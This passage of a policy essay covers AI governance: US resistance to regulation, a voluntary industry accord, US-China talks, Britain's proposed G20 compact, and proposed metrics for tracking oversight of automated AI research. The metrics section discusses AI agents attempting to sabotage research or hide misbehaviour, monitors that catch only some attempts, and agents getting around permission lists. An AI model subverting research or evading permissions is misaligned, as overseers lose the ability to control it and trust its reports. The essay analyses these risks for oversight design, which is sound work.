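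The administration also argues that rules written now would do damage before anyone knew which ones were needed. Vice-President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In an executive order that December, the administration argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold American companies back, especially start-ups that can't afford to comply with 50 sets of rules. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", a post quoted in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The argument, in plainer terms, is that an elected leader who can respond to events may do better than a fixed rule that soon goes out of date.

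The point about China is a serious objection to a long pause by the United States alone, and Amodei accepts part of it. He wants to keep restricting exports to China while the two countries negotiate. But the objection doesn't count against an agreement that both could verify, and it has less force against a delay that is short compared with America's lead. Winning the race also helps a country only if it can control the AI it has built. Relying on the president's judgement is a problem because he can respond only to what he knows about, and companies don't have to tell him about most of their internal research.

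Trump has supported voluntary measures. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. But no one can enforce it, so a company that breaks it risks only its reputation. A new Congress with a Democratic majority might be more willing to pass a law, but Punto Informatico notes that Trump could veto it.

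### Agreements between states

Two countries can face the same choice as the two companies in the example, with even less ability to inspect each other. After a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on advanced AI. Such a channel can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not let either side check how fast the other's laboratories are working.

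Trust is also scarce. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's first essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The suspicion is easy to understand, because the essay proposed that democracies coordinate first and approach authoritarian governments later. A Chinese official might reasonably ask whether limiting the speed of AI development would keep the United States ahead.

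Britain is trying to bring in more countries. It takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" under which people always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
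- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Like the Rome Declaration's rule, the first of these principles protects control but not participation. None of the four limits the speed of development or specifies who could order a company to stop. The AI Security Institute plans to publish draft technical standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, which may make the principles more specific. For instance, the standards could define "step in" as a person being able to shut down every copy of a model within a set time, which inspectors could test.

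According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, leaders would agree the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. By then, if Anthropic keeps up its present pace, it will have made as much further progress as used to take it two years. The Straits Times reports that Burnham acknowledges the world can't wait for the summit. He also needs the support of an American president who has dismissed international guardrails. The US counterpart of Britain's institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, so Washington would have few experts of its own to check compliance.

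### From measurement to a limit

Any of these bodies would need to know how far automation had gone before deciding to slow it. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for measuring this. Five come from experiments: how well AI performs research tasks, how it compares with people and with teams of people and AI, what share of deliberate sabotage a company's oversight catches, how AI does on tests for misaligned behaviour, and how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a given ability. Two come from staff surveys, on productivity and on AI's part in major decisions. Three come from daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how often AI's work is defective, and attempts by AI to subvert the research. The other four describe the organisation: the number and performance of its researchers, what it uses its computing power for, how much of its research spending goes on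 computing, and what it permits AI to do without approval.

Four of them bear most directly on whether people are still in control.

| Metric | What a company would record | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in setting research priorities, starting training runs and releasing models | Staff may not notice how far an AI summary has shaped their choice |
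| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including oversight, from automatic time-tracking | An hour of careless review counts as much as an hour of careful review |
| Subversion incidents | The number and severity of real attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | The count includes only the attempts that somebody detects |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take, and which need a person's approval or review | Agents may find ways to do things the list forbids |

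Companies could start with surveys of decisions, time records and permission lists, which Chan and colleagues consider the most feasible ways to track oversight. A company would still have to decide which decisions count as high-stakes, protect its researchers' privacy, and collect permissions from many teams and keep them up to date. Counting subversion incidents is harder because the industry has no agreed definition of one and companies must build systems to detect them.

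A number that is useful for noticing a trend may be a poor basis for a legal limit. Suppose a company's AI agents try to subvert its research ten times in a quarter, and its monitors catch 20% of the attempts. The company reports two. The next quarter, it improves both its models and its monitors, so the agents make only five attempts and the monitors catch 80% of them. It now reports four. A regulator who allowed no more than three reported attempts would punish the company for becoming safer and give it a reason to look less carefully.

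If a minimum number of hours of oversight were required, staff might leave reviews open on their screens to reach it. A cap on AI's part in major decisions would depend on people admitting how much they had relied on it. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI plays a growing part in important decisions while more of its work turns out to be defective, that is much more worrying than either change alone. They also favour confidential reporting, which would reduce the temptation to make the figures look good for investors.

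Permission lists would be the easiest to turn into a rule, because they already consist of limits. A law could forbid AI systems from starting a frontier training run, changing the monitoring of their own work or widening their own permissions without a person's approval. Inspectors could compare the list with the company's logs and test whether an agent can get around it. Approval is harder to inspect, because a person who signs everything would satisfy the rule. Inspectors would also need something like a comprehension audit to find out whether that person understood what they were allowing.
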